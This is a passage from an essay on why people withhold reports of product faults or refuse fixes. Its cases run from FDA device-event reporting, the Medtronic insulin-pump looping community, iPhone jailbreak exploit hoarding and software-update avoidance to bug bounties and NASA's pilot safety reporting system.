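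The share of all deaths in the wrong category is therefore 31,600 ÷ (151,000 + 31,600), or about 17%. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* wrongly gives this share as nearly a quarter, based on a misreading of the 23%. Even 17% is a serious problem, because the FDA routinely reviews in full only the reports filed as deaths.

Some manufacturers also report many events together, which makes the record harder to read. In 2019 the FDA said it had ended a programme that let manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets in place of individual reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study which found that the FDA had continued to allow summary reports under unpublished exemptions. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer did not identify a problem with the device or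 with how someone used it. Another 11% wrongly gave the number of events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 adverse events.

### Reports from patients

Patients file few reports directly with the FDA. According to Schneider, more than 95% of MAUDE reports come from manufacturers, so patients, hospitals, importers and individual clinicians together file less than 5%. Even for a single product, the sterilisation implant Essure, manufacturers filed 90% of the 2018 reports analysed in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023).

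Patients may complain more often than this suggests, because when a patient calls the manufacturer and the manufacturer tells the FDA, MAUDE shows a manufacturer's report. Something similar happens with doctors. *Reporter's occupation and source of adverse device event reports*, by Kavanagh, Brown and colleagues, found that doctors sent only 0.49% of their reports directly to the FDA, and that these direct reports made up 0.09% of all reports in MAUDE. Together, these percentages imply that doctors were the original source of about 18% of all reports.

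The FDA could work out a similar figure for patients. Its files have codes for reports from a patient, a relative or a consumer, but *MDR Data Files* gives no totals for them. A proper count would have to combine patients' own reports to the FDA with the manufacturers' reports that began as a patient's complaint.

A complaint can also change before it reaches the regulator. *Understanding Variation Among Medical Device Reporting Sources* finds that hospitals attribute the event to a problem with the product in 56.7% of their reports, while manufacturers do so in 29.2% of theirs. Hospitals and manufacturers report on different mixes of devices, which could explain much of the gap. Still, a patient who complains only to the manufacturer relies on it to describe what went wrong.

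Even a complete count of patients' reports would not show how many patients noticed a fault and did not report it. According to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* (MAUDE), underreporting makes it impossible to calculate from its data how often adverse events occur.

### Why so many reports go missing

Staff don't always recognise that an event is reportable. Power morcellators cut up tissue inside the body so surgeons can remove it through a small opening. If the tissue contains an undetected cancer, the device can spread it. The FDA had known since 1991 that morcellators could spread tissue, but it received no adverse event reports about this until December 2013.

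Marcia Crosse of GAO told Ong, in *Marcia Crosse*, that hospitals were used to reporting a device that broke during surgery or left a piece behind, but less used to the idea that a device could work as intended and still cause harm. That explains some of the missing reports, but some hospitals were also not complying with reporting requirements. The FDA inspected 17 hospitals in December 2015 and found that the vast majority had not filed timely reports of injuries and deaths caused by devices.

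Many health professionals recognise a problem but don't report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools studies in which about 45% of health professionals had encountered a device-related adverse event and only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied enormously between studies, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for any particular hospital.

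Some hospital staff may not know where to report device problems. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* describes a Saudi hospital where more than 66% of intensive care nurses had experienced errors with devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system.

People who do report may hear nothing back. In 1997, representatives of hospitals and manufacturers told the GAO that they did not know how the FDA used their reports. The FDA did not routinely tell hospitals what it had learned or what anyone had done about a fault. A nurse in this position will put p, the chance in the decision rule that a report changes anything, close to zero, so even a short form may not seem worth the time.

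The effect of liability on reporting is harder to measure. According to *US government audit identifies ‘challenges’ in FDA’s monitoring of medical devices*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), former sales representatives have alleged that some manufacturers don't report malfunctions because they want to avoid responsibility. These allegations don't show how common the practice is, but the motive is plausible because lawyers for injured patients can also read the reports in MAUDE.

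The FDA is also making such reports easier to search. In March 2026 it launched a single database for adverse events involving all the products it regulates, and planned to replace MAUDE with it in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, says that the duty to report stays the same but predicts more scrutiny from plaintiffs' lawyers. That scrutiny could lead companies to report more promptly or to write more guarded reports. The FDA removes the names of patients' hospitals and of the people who report, so manufacturers are the most exposed.

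These causes of ordinary underreporting would remain even if every patient were certain of keeping their treatment. In the 1986 survey, hospital staff reported more when a report was likely to bring a repair. This is evidence against hospitals staying silent for fear of losing a device they rely on, though that could happen in principle.

Regulators can depend less on people coming forward by using active surveillance, which means searching health records and insurance claims for signs that a device is causing harm. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) reports that researchers writing in the BMJ called support for active surveillance essential. ICIJ reports that the FDA's programme had covered only two types of product 12 years after Congress ordered it, partly because hospitals and insurers, who blamed the administrative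 burden, rarely recorded which device a patient had.

Active surveillance would catch many problems that busy nurses don't report. It would be much less useful when patients hide symptoms from their doctors, since those symptoms never get into the records.

### Trial participants who fear removal

Some patients in clinical trials have a strong reason to hide symptoms. Someone with advanced cancer may have run out of standard treatments and be taking an experimental drug that is available only in the trial. If the drug causes severe nausea, the patient could lose access to it by telling the study team.

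Three staff members at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, worry that trial participants may be afraid to report side effects. The centre's *Patient-Reported Side Effects* gives fear of removal from the trial as a possible reason, especially for patients who see it as their last chance. Thomas Atkinson, a behavioural scientist there, called it "human nature" to worry that constant reports of pain or nausea might get a person removed from a trial.

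This is the clearest description of a withheld report in the medical evidence here, but it is an impression from three people at one hospital. They also gave other explanations. Asia McCoy, a trials nurse, said some participants don't want to make an extra trip to the hospital or don't want the staff to think they complain too much. A participant who stays at home to avoid the extra trip is saving effort rather than protecting access to the drug.

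In the decision rule, p is high for a participant in a small trial because the study team will probably act on a report of severe symptoms. L is also very large if no other treatment exists. This combination should discourage reporting more than almost anything else in medicine. Pilots who avoid medical care for fear of losing their licence face a similar choice, but these patients may expect to lose their lives rather than a career.

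However, participants may overestimate the loss. Lauren Kaplanis, another trials nurse at the hospital, said that a patient with many symptoms may be able to stay on the drug at a lower dose or take a temporary break. Both options avoid ending treatment, but they will only encourage someone to report if that person hears about them early, preferably before the first side effect.

A side effect can lead to one participant's removal, but it can also stop the whole trial. McCoy said that data about symptoms can "shut down a protocol", which would take the drug away from everyone in the trial. A participant who is doing well on the drug might therefore keep quiet about a serious symptom even with a firm promise of staying in the trial, because that promise can't guarantee that the trial will continue.

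A survey of participants would need to separate fear of being removed from the trial from other reasons for not reporting a symptom, such as embarrassment, the burden of travel and thinking the symptom was trivial, much as the concussion surveys separated athletes' motives. The survey would best be done after the trial by someone who has no say over treatment, because a participant who is hiding nausea from the study team is unlikely to admit it on a form that the team will read.

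### Checklists and open questions

Patients leave out a great deal even when they have no obvious reason to hide it. The usual way to find out about side effects is to ask an open question, such as whether the patient has had any problems with the medicine. Patients report far more side effects when they are given a checklist that names each symptom.

Zimmerman (2010), in *Underrecognition of Clinically Significant Side Effects in Depressed Outpatients*, cites a trial by Bent and colleagues in men with enlarged prostates. Participants taking a placebo reported about 20 times as many side effects when given a checklist as when asked an open question. In other trials Zimmerman cites, checklists produced up to about ten times as many reports.

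The men in Bent's comparison were taking a placebo, so most of the symptoms they ticked were probably ordinary headaches, tiredness and poor sleep. A checklist picks up real side effects that patients would otherwise leave out, but also many unrelated complaints. The 20-fold increase therefore can't mean that 95% of true drug reactions go unreported when patients are asked an open question.

Zimmerman's own study involved 300 outpatients on medication for depression. After an appointment, the psychiatrist handed each patient an envelope containing a checklist of 31 side effects, which the patient filled in and gave to a secretary. Five of the six psychiatrists did not know what the study was testing. The patients ticked 2,301 side effects, while the psychiatrists had written down 167. Zimmerman describes the difference as 20-fold, although these totals give a ratio closer to 14.

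Many of the extra side effects were mild or occasional. But on the checklist, patients reported about three times as many frequent or daily side effects as the psychiatrists had recorded in total. Open questions therefore miss symptoms that matter to patients, though by a much smaller factor than the headline number.

The most likely explanation is that patients don't think to mention their side effects. Zimmerman suggests that they had grown used to them and stopped bringing them up, which is plausible because about two-thirds had been in treatment for more than a year. Someone determined to hide a symptom could leave the box blank, so the large increase in reported symptoms with a checklist is a sign that patients weren't deliberately hiding most of them.

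But a checklist can also bring out problems that people were deliberately hiding. Leaving a symptom out of a conversation is easier than denying it when asked directly. The psychiatrists in the study regularly asked about sexual problems because they thought some patients would be too embarrassed to raise them, and sexual problems were the side effect they recorded most often. If a direct question can overcome embarrassment, it might sometimes also overcome a fear of losing the treatment.

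The envelope may also have made patients who liked the drug and feared losing it feel safer ticking the boxes. Patients gave their answers to a secretary for a research study, and the psychiatrist who could change their prescription was not going to read them that day. The study can't separate the effect of being asked about each symptom from the effect of telling someone other than the psychiatrist.

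A trial could separate them by giving every participant the same checklist and randomly varying who reads it. Half the forms would go to the team that decides on treatment, and half to independent researchers who would contact the team only in an emergency. If participants whose forms went to the researchers reported severe symptoms much more often, fear of the consequences would be a good explanation, because both groups would have had the same reminders. Participants would have to know about the emergency rule, which might make some cautious about reporting the worst symptoms.

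### The Philips breathing machines

Trial participants may lose a treatment if they report a side effect. In the 2021 Philips recall, the manufacturer announced the fault, and patients had to decide whether to keep using a machine that might be harming them.

Most of the machines treated sleep apnea by pushing air through a mask to keep the airway open, and the ventilators helped people breathe or breathed for them. About 1,300 users complained to Philips during 2020, according to *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices*. Several had found black particles in the machine's air path. Eleven patients had symptoms that needed treatment, such as headaches, coughs and sinus infections, but none of the complaints involved a hospital stay or a death.

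Philips looked into the cause, and on 26 April 2021 it disclosed the problem in a quarterly report to shareholders. It announced the recall seven weeks later, on 14 June. The recall covered about 5 million machines worldwide.

The early complaints show that people who depend on a machine sometimes report its faults, perhaps because complaining seemed safe at the time. A user who found black dust in the tube in 2020 could reasonably expect advice or a new part, and had little reason to think the complaint would help take millions of machines out of use. The 1,300 complaints cannot show how many other users saw the dust and said nothing, or how many never looked.

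Giving up a recalled breathing machine can also be dangerous. Untreated sleep apnea can lead to other illnesses and even death, and someone who needs a ventilator to breathe can't switch it off while waiting for another. Dan Bisogno felt dreadful after sleeping without his recalled machine, so he had reason to fear both using it and stopping. For patients like him, keeping the old machine until a new one arrived could be the safer choice, and it would be unfair to treat them like car owners who never get round to a free repair.

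Complaints to Philips can't show how many people did this. Many sleep apnea machines record their hours of use, so a health service could compare those records before and after June 2021 and check whether people with a replacement on the way gave up the old machine sooner. But when a machine stops recording use, its owner may have stopped treatment altogether or bought a different machine.

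## Software flaws that users want left open

In June 2019 the medical device maker Medtronic recalled a range of old insulin pumps because someone nearby could use their radio link to change a patient's dose. Many owners kept their pumps because the same weakness let them connect the pumps to software that worked out their insulin doses. Philips' customers, by contrast, kept their recalled breathing machines despite the fault.

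Doug Boss, a 55-year-old IT worker in Texas with type 1 diabetes, already had a new insulin pump under warranty at home. But in 2018 he drove to a police-station car park to buy used Medtronic pumps from a stranger he had found on Craigslist, according to Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019).

### Why the flaw was useful

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin, which controls blood sugar, so they must take it, and very high or very low blood sugar can kill them. An insulin pump delivers doses through a thin tube, while a sensor under the skin measures glucose. For years the two devices weren't connected, so patients had to read the sensor, count the carbohydrates in every meal and set the pump's dose themselves. Boss had not slept well in a decade because his glucose alarm kept waking him to calculate a dose.

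The old Medtronic insulin pumps accepted commands by radio and did too little to check who was sending them. An attacker could exploit this to give a patient too much insulin, or none. In 2014 a few hackers realised that patients could exploit it too. Their software reads the glucose sensor, predicts glucose levels and adjusts the pump every few minutes. Users call this looping, and the two best-known systems, OpenAPS and Loop, are free. Loopers still enter their meals, but the software corrects for a miscounted snack or a longer walk than planned.

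Newer Medtronic pumps don't accept these outside commands, and owners can't put the older software back on them, according to *Compatible Pump*, part of LoopKit's guide for Loop users. Loop users therefore wanted pumps from before the fix, and these sold second-hand for about $500.

Diabettech's *Inside the Medtronic recall. What should we make of it?*, an article written for loopers, traces public reports of the weakness to 2011, when Jay Radcliffe showed that he could control his own pump wirelessly. In its security bulletin, Medtronic (2019) credited Radcliffe and other outside researchers, along with Billy Rios, Jonathan Butts and Jesse Young for more recent work. By 2019, loopers who said nothing to Medtronic were not hiding the weakness from it, but they could still refuse the remedy.

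### The exchange offer

FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) recommended that patients replace the pumps because Medtronic could not patch them, and said the agency knew of no harm from the weakness.

About 4,000 American patients may have had an affected pump, according to ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019). That figure is not a count of loopers, since some of these patients presumably used their pumps in the ordinary way. Naked Security's *Medtronic rushes to replace insulin pumps after flaws found* adds that an unknown number of other people had got their pumps through third parties. Medtronic wrote to the customers in its records, so these people might never have received the letter.

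Medtronic let customers still under warranty swap their pump for a MiniMed 670G. Everyone else could buy an upgrade through their insurer, or hand over the old pump and pay $399 for a refurbished 670G. The $399 offer ran until the end of 2019, according to *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked* (Gordon, 2019).

The exchange cost a looper without a warranty about $900, including the $500 that the old pump would have sold for. That was a reasonable price, since a new Medtronic pump listed at more than $7,000. The 670G also automated part of insulin delivery, with the FDA's approval, but it worked only with Medtronic's own sensor and software. A lower price would not have addressed the objections of the loopers who spoke to Nextgov. They preferred their own systems because they had more freedom to set a glucose target and could keep the sensor they liked.

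Many loopers also thought the danger was tiny. Boss pointed out that he was far more likely to forget to log a cup of coffee than to meet a hacker who knew his pump's serial number. Diabettech argued that a patient would notice an attack because the pumps take more than 15 minutes to deliver the largest single dose, though a sleeping patient might not. Caroline Messer, an endocrinologist in New York, told Gordon that it was hard to imagine anyone plotting such an attack, but she still supported the recall.

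Others distrusted Medtronic's motives. In the comments below Naked Security's article, one reader repeated a Facebook group's theory that the company wanted to get the pumps back from clinicians before they could give them to loopers. Other readers replied that recalls cost companies money. One had phoned a Medtronic helpline in another country and found the staff in no hurry to take the pumps back, which counts against the theory. A user who believes, rightly or wrongly, that a safety notice is a sales tactic will put a low value on the fix.

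It is much less clear how many loopers refused the exchange. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *People are hacking diabetes pumps* says that people didn't want to return their pumps because they were hacking them, but gives no number. In a patient forum thread, *FDA warns of security risks in certain Medtronic insulin pumps*, one member doubted that many existing loopers, if any, would heed the warning. These are reasonable accounts of the mood, but they can't be used to estimate a recall completion rate.

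Medtronic didn't insist on the exchange either. Its *Urgent Field Safety Notification* recommended that patients talk to their doctor about a newer pump and take precautions in the meantime. A later notice to customers, *Urgent* (2023), said they did not have to replace the pump. Diabettech reports that an FDA representative had called a full recall impractical and counterproductive, given how many loopers relied on the pumps.

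So a patient could comply with the letter and keep the pump, but couldn't keep looping with it, because one of the precautions was not to use software that Medtronic hadn't authorised. Loopers who carried on were refusing even the mildest version of the remedy.

### What loopers stood to lose

The best estimate of the benefit comes from CREATE, a randomised trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. It assigned 44 people with type 1 diabetes to open-source automated insulin delivery and 53 to a pump and sensor without it. Participants were 7 to 70 years old. The main outcome was the share of time their glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, measured during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

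That share rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the open-source group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours 21 minutes a day. No one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) or diabetic ketoacidosis (an emergency caused by too little insulin).

A looper who went back to manual dosing would lose those three hours. One who accepted a 670G would lose less, since it also automates some of the dosing, but CREATE didn't compare the 670G with looping. The trial also used another company's modern pump, so it measured the value of the software and not of the old Medtronic hardware. The old pumps were no longer under warranty and weren't waterproof, and one looper covered hers in packing tape to keep the sweat out.

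In a larger study, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021) collected six months of data from 558 people who had chosen to start looping. The users' time in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. The gain was bigger at night, from 66% to 76%, which fits what loopers say about sleep. The study had no control group, and these users already had good glucose control, which left less room to improve.

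Severe hypoglycaemia fell about tenfold, from 181 to 18.7 events per 100 person-years. That figure needs more caution because participants reported the earlier events from memory, and some may have started using Loop just after a bad few months, when their rate was likely to fall anyway. Looping also has risks. Fierce Biotech's *Medtronic recalls DIY-favored insulin pumps, citing cybersecurity risks* notes that shortly before the recall the FDA had warned against do-it-yourself systems, citing an overdose that needed medical attention.

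In the same study, 37 of the new Loop users had previously used a 670G. They had tried roughly what Medtronic was offering and looked for something else, though a study of Loop users would not include people who tried a 670G and were happy with it.

### When another pump became available

In April 2019, two months before the recall, Loop's developers added support for the Omnipod, a tubeless pump that people could still buy new. Lum and colleagues enrolled participants between January and August that year. Of their 558 new users, 90% used Loop only with an Omnipod and 6% only with an old Medtronic pump.

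Newcomers, then, mostly wanted the automation and had no attachment to the flaw. Their choices are weaker evidence about people who already owned a Medtronic pump, knew its quirks and had a couple of spares. Older users were more likely to choose Medtronic, and 19% of those aged 50 and over did.

Omnipod's manufacturer still didn't support looping. The official route came through Tidepool, a nonprofit whose version of Loop received FDA clearance in January 2023. By then the FDA had set criteria for pumps, sensors and dosing software from different companies to work together. Under this arrangement, manufacturers design and test pumps to accept commands from outside software, so patients no longer need a missing security check to get the same result.

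Patients couldn't get Tidepool Loop as soon as it was cleared. Tidepool explained that it was waiting for a compatible pump, and later that year Medtronic and Tidepool dropped the one they had planned together, according to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*. The first American product based on Tidepool Loop, twiist, went on sale on 7 July 2025. diaTribe's *twiist* reports that users can set a glucose target as low as 87 milligrams per decilitre, considerably lower than other approved systems allow, and that they gained a choice of sensors in 2026.

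These were the freedoms loopers had said they would miss. Under the decision rule, an approved system that offers them reduces L, the service loss, without making the old pump more dangerous or the new one cheaper. The approved system arrived six years after Medtronic asked people to give up their pumps. LoopKit's guide still lists the old models as compatible, and *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* reports more than 10,000 users of open-source systems.

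### Phone flaws kept from Apple

Loopers couldn't have kept their flaw secret even if they had wanted to. Some iPhone developers did keep flaws secret, and they said why.

Apple restricts the software that an iPhone can run. A jailbreak is a program that exploits a flaw in Apple's software to remove those restrictions, so that owners can install and change what they like. Publishing a jailbreak also lets Apple find the flaw and patch it, whether or not the developer intends this.

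In October 2010 George Hotz, a well-known hacker who goes by Geohot, kept one flaw in reserve by leaving it out of a jailbreak he was releasing. iClarified's *Geohot Has Another Untethered Jailbreak Exploit* (2010) reports that he used another developer's work instead so that Apple wouldn't learn about the flaw. iClarified's *Chronic Dev Team Finds 5 Userland Exploits in iOS 5* (2011) reports that in September 2011 a group called the Chronic Dev Team announced it had found five flaws in a forthcoming version of the iPhone's software. The group kept the details secret, hoping that Apple would not fix the flaws before the release.

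By 2013 developers were holding flaws in reserve. Engadget's *Why you can't have an iPhone 5 jailbreak yet* (2013) describes a team that had a working jailbreak for the iPhone 5 but held off releasing it until it could find a second flaw to replace the one Apple would patch. Two months later Apple patched the flaws behind a popular jailbreak called evasi0n. David Wang, one of its makers, said the team had others but was saving them, according to Softpedia's *Hacker David Wang (@planetbeing) says his team doesn't want to waste exploits* (2013). Another developer, p0sixninja, planned to hold his back until the next major version of the software, or the one after that (his reasons are in iClarified's *P0sixninja Will Hold Back His Jailbreak Exploits for iOS 7* (2013)).

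These are good examples of withheld reports because the developers themselves explained why they stayed silent. The remedy was general, but p was still close to 1 because only a few people knew about each flaw and Apple was certain to act. Siguza (2025), who has written jailbreaks, recalls that when someone published a jailbreak flaw without warning in 2020, Apple released a patch for that one bug a week later.

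Besides control of their own phones, jailbreak developers could gain attention and sometimes money from a new jailbreak, so a flaw kept in reserve was worth more to them than to an ordinary owner. Most people with jailbroken phones didn't know how the jailbreak worked, so they had nothing to withhold. They practiced remedy refusal instead, since they only had to decline Apple's next update to keep the jailbreak.

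People may also have innocent reasons for not reporting a flaw. In March 2021 the researcher Saar Amar found a flaw in Apple's software and set it aside, planning to prepare a more complete submission in August. Apple patched the flaw before he reported it. Sophos notes that researchers often hold on to bugs for similar reasons. Apple cannot tell a researcher who is still preparing a report from a developer who is hoarding a flaw.

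When users keep a flaw open, other people stay exposed. In 2019 Apple accidentally undid an earlier patch, and a developer quickly released a free jailbreak that worked on fully updated iPhones. According to MacRumors' *Apple Accidentally Unpatches Vulnerability, Leading to New iOS 12.4 Jailbreak* (2019), it was the first public jailbreak in a while because developers kept most jailbreak code private to stop Apple patching it. Ned Williamson, a researcher at Google, said that someone could use the same bug to install spyware. Owners who jailbreak their phones get something in return for that risk, but other owners of the same model don't.

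Online games create a similar temptation on a smaller scale. A player who reports a way to duplicate a valuable item can expect the developer to fix the bug, and perhaps also to take back the copies and ban the account. The player therefore has reason to keep quiet, both to keep using the bug and to avoid a penalty.

### Updates that teach people to avoid updates

Few people ever find a security flaw, but nearly everyone has to decide whether to install an update. The same update can fix a flaw and change something the user liked, and the user often can't get the fix without the change.

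In *Betrayed by Updates* (2014), Kami Vaniea, Emilee Rader and Rick Wash studied how bad experiences with software updates affect later decisions. They interviewed 37 Windows users who were not computer experts. Many of those who had been through a bad update responded by avoiding later ones, including some that mattered for security. Some had found that an update rearranged a familiar program or added features they didn't want. Others couldn't tell whether an update was worth the bother, or didn't understand why a program that seemed to work needed one.

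The decision rule describes this fairly well. Most users don't see the value of a security fix, because when it works, nothing happens, but they see a new menu layout every day. After one or two bad experiences, they raise their estimate of L for the next update and see little benefit to weigh against it.

Interviews with 37 people can show how users reason, but not how many computers go unpatched as a result. In *Out of the Loop* (2014), the same research group compared the participants' accounts with logs from their computers. Twenty-eight had misunderstood something about what their computer was doing, and more than half were unable to manage it the way they intended. Some people who thought they were refusing updates were probably getting them, and some who wanted updates were not. A count of unpatched computers would therefore overstate how many users refuse updates, much as a low recall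 completion rate overstates how many car owners refuse repairs.

Later studies have used larger samples. Vaniea and Yasmeen Rashidi collected contrasting stories about updates from 307 people for *Tales of Software Updates* (2016). They found problems at every stage of updating, from learning that an update existed to repairing what it had broken. Arunesh Mathur and Marshini Chetty surveyed 477 Android users in 2017 and found that those who avoided automatic app updates were more likely to have had bad experiences with updates. These users also tended to take fewer risks and to be more alert to security.

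The Android result is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who dislike updates may simply remember the bad ones better. A software company could test this by sending a random half of its users a security fix alone and the other half the same fix bundled with a redesign, then comparing how quickly each group installs the next update. If the redesign group is slower, the redesign has made users delay later updates, including any security fixes they contain.

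Avoiding an update is occasionally safer. In 2019, an Apple update accidentally reintroduced a vulnerability that the previous version had fixed, so people who installed it promptly were exposed again. Nobody could have known this in advance, and skipping updates is still a poor general policy, but the incident is easy to remember.

### Sony removes a feature

With most bad updates the loss is a side effect. In 2010 Sony issued one whose main purpose was to take something away.

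Early PlayStation 3 consoles had a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install another operating system, usually Linux, and use the console as a general computer. In January 2010 Hotz, who held back his iPhone flaw later that year, announced that he had used OtherOS to break into the console's protected systems. On 1 April Sony released an update that removed the feature, citing security concerns.

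Owners could decline the update, but they would lose access to Sony's online network and the ability to play new games that required it. Whatever they chose, they lost something the console could do when they bought it. Refusing was the obvious choice for owners who used Linux and never played online, but those who did both had no good option. Tesla also removed a feature, rolling stops, through an over-the-air update, but that feature was a danger on public roads, whereas Sony was mainly protecting its own system against copying and tampering.

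The change also gave some owners a reason not to send in a broken console. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which had built a computing cluster out of PlayStation 3s running Linux, told the news site Ars Technica in 2010 that consoles came back from Sony with the new software and would no longer run another operating system. An owner who uses OtherOS may hesitate to report even an unrelated fault, such as a dead disc drive, because the console would come back with a fix for someone else's problem, and that fix removes OtherOS.

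Sony may not have gained much security from the update. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed how to defeat much of the console's protection, and said the removal of OtherOS had motivated its work. Hackers have a reason to present themselves as the injured party, and others might have broken the console anyway. Still, the update gave some skilled people a grievance and a reason not to help Sony. The company later settled an American class action over the feature's removal for $3.75 million.

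### Coordinated disclosure

The standard way to handle a software flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company privately, the company prepares a fix, and the finder then publishes the details. The finder usually sets a deadline so that the company can't delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days. If a company patches the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the fix.

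Williamson disclosed the iPhone flaw in the usual way. According to Bitdefender, he found it in March 2019 and published the details only after Apple had patched it in May. This worked as intended until Apple undid its own patch. Then the published details made the flaw easier to exploit.

The Medtronic case shows why people who find flaws want a deadline. Rios and Butts spent months negotiating with the company and regulators without getting a fix. Diabettech, citing an article in *Wired*, recounts that they then built an app to demonstrate that an attacker could kill a patient, and showed it to the FDA. The recall followed. For the researchers, this was a success after a long delay. The loopers, who had the most to lose from the remedy, had no formal part in the process.

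Finders also need legal protection, because testing a system's security can look like breaking into it. Many companies promise not to sue people who follow their disclosure rules, a promise known as a safe harbour. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the country's main anti-hacking law. In the decision rule, these measures reduce d, the risk of a penalty, but don't change L.

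### Can a bounty outweigh a flaw?

A bug bounty, a payment to someone who reports a flaw, raises r. Apple was slow to offer one. In March 2014 it credited the makers of evasi0n with finding several of the flaws it had just fixed, but paid them nothing because it had no bounty programme (MacRumors' *Apple Credits Jailbreak Team for iOS 7.1* (2014)). It started an invitation-only programme in 2016, opened it to everyone in 2019, and raised the top reward to $2 million in 2025.

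Suppose a developer is the only person who knows about a phone flaw, and Apple is certain to patch it if told, so p = 1. Using made-up figures, say the developer values the fix at $100, the lost jailbreak at $5,000, and the time and risk of writing the report at $1,000. The developer reports if 100 − 5,000 + r > 1,000, so the bounty r must be more than $5,900. Apple now pays well above that for a serious flaw, so a bounty can easily outweigh one person's wish to keep control of a phone.

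Apple would have more trouble competing with other buyers. *$1M Bounty for iPhone Hack* (Schneier, 2015) covers an outside bounty of $1 million for a remote iPhone hack, offered when Apple was still paying nothing. Companies that buy flaws at these prices generally want them kept secret. A developer willing to sell would give up the $1 million by reporting to Apple, so in the example Apple would have to offer more than $1,005,900. Many people would never sell to such a buyer, and for them the lower figure still applies.

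Developers seem to have changed their behaviour. Siguza writes that publishing an unpatched iPhone flaw was common a decade ago and is now extremely rare. Bounties may be part of the reason, but Apple has also made its software harder to break, and private buyers have kept paying for flaws. Some flaws that would once have become jailbreaks may now go to people who use them for spying. Fewer public jailbreaks therefore don't prove that Apple hears about more flaws.

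When a whole community depends on a flaw, a company offering a bounty needs only one member to report it. If only loopers had known about the weakness in the Medtronic pumps, and Medtronic had been able to patch them remotely, a single looper tempted by $10,000 could have ended the secret. That person would have received the reward, while thousands of others would have lost their automated insulin. Loopers who cared about the rest of the group would include those losses in L, making $10,000 look very small. They would still have to hope that everyone else felt the same way, which is one reason secrets like this last longer in a team of four than in a Facebook group.

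### Why ordinary users get less from these programmes

A professional researcher usually loses little when a flaw is patched. The researcher may not even use the product, and gets a payment, public credit and something to present at a conference. Coordinated disclosure suits researchers well because it was designed around their worries about being ignored, sued or left unpaid.

An ordinary user who notices a fault usually has less reason to report it than a security researcher does. Bounty programmes typically pay only for the first report of a security flaw that the finder can demonstrate, so a vague account of a phone behaving oddly doesn't qualify. Safe harbours protect people who were testing a system in good faith, which is less reassuring to a gamer who has used a bug to duplicate gold for six months and now wants to report it. The user also loses any benefit the flaw provided once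 it is patched.

Payment would not solve the problem for many of these users. Boss wanted to sleep through the night, and the Air Force laboratory wanted a repaired console that would still run Linux.

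## Pilots: protected reports of mistakes, concealed illness

An American pilot who accidentally strays from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA and, under certain conditions, avoid a fine or suspension. If the same pilot tells a medical examiner about depression, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may ground the pilot for months.

The comparison is useful because the same pilots face both systems. With illness, though, the fault is in the person rather than in a product. The fix is to treat or ground the pilot, who stands to lose the ability to fly and often a salary too.

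### How pilots report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

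The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Within four months it had agreed that NASA should receive the reports, because people would report more if the agency that punishes pilots never learned their names. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has operated since April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes the event on a paper or online form. A strip on the form identifies the reporter.
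2. NASA screens the report. It refers information about crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and information about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. An analyst may first use it to contact the reporter with questions.
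4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA's *UAS Safety*, written for drone operators, explains that this includes removing or generalising dates and times.
5. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes selected reports in a searchable database.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. But it may hear about the mistake in some other way, for instance from a controller, and then the receipt becomes valuable. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if

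- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate,
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competency,
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver works like insurance, in that filing takes the pilot a little time and helps legally only if the FAA learns of the mistake independently. A pilot who is sure that nobody else noticed gains no protection by reporting, but also risks very little. Under the decision rule, the system lowers the expected penalty, and fixing a mistake that is already over usually doesn't require taking anything away from the pilot.

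Pilots can't always tell whether the waiver will cover them. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm article, describes a case in which the NTSB agreed that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. The programme requires inadvertence, so a pilot who didn't act deliberately may still face a suspension.

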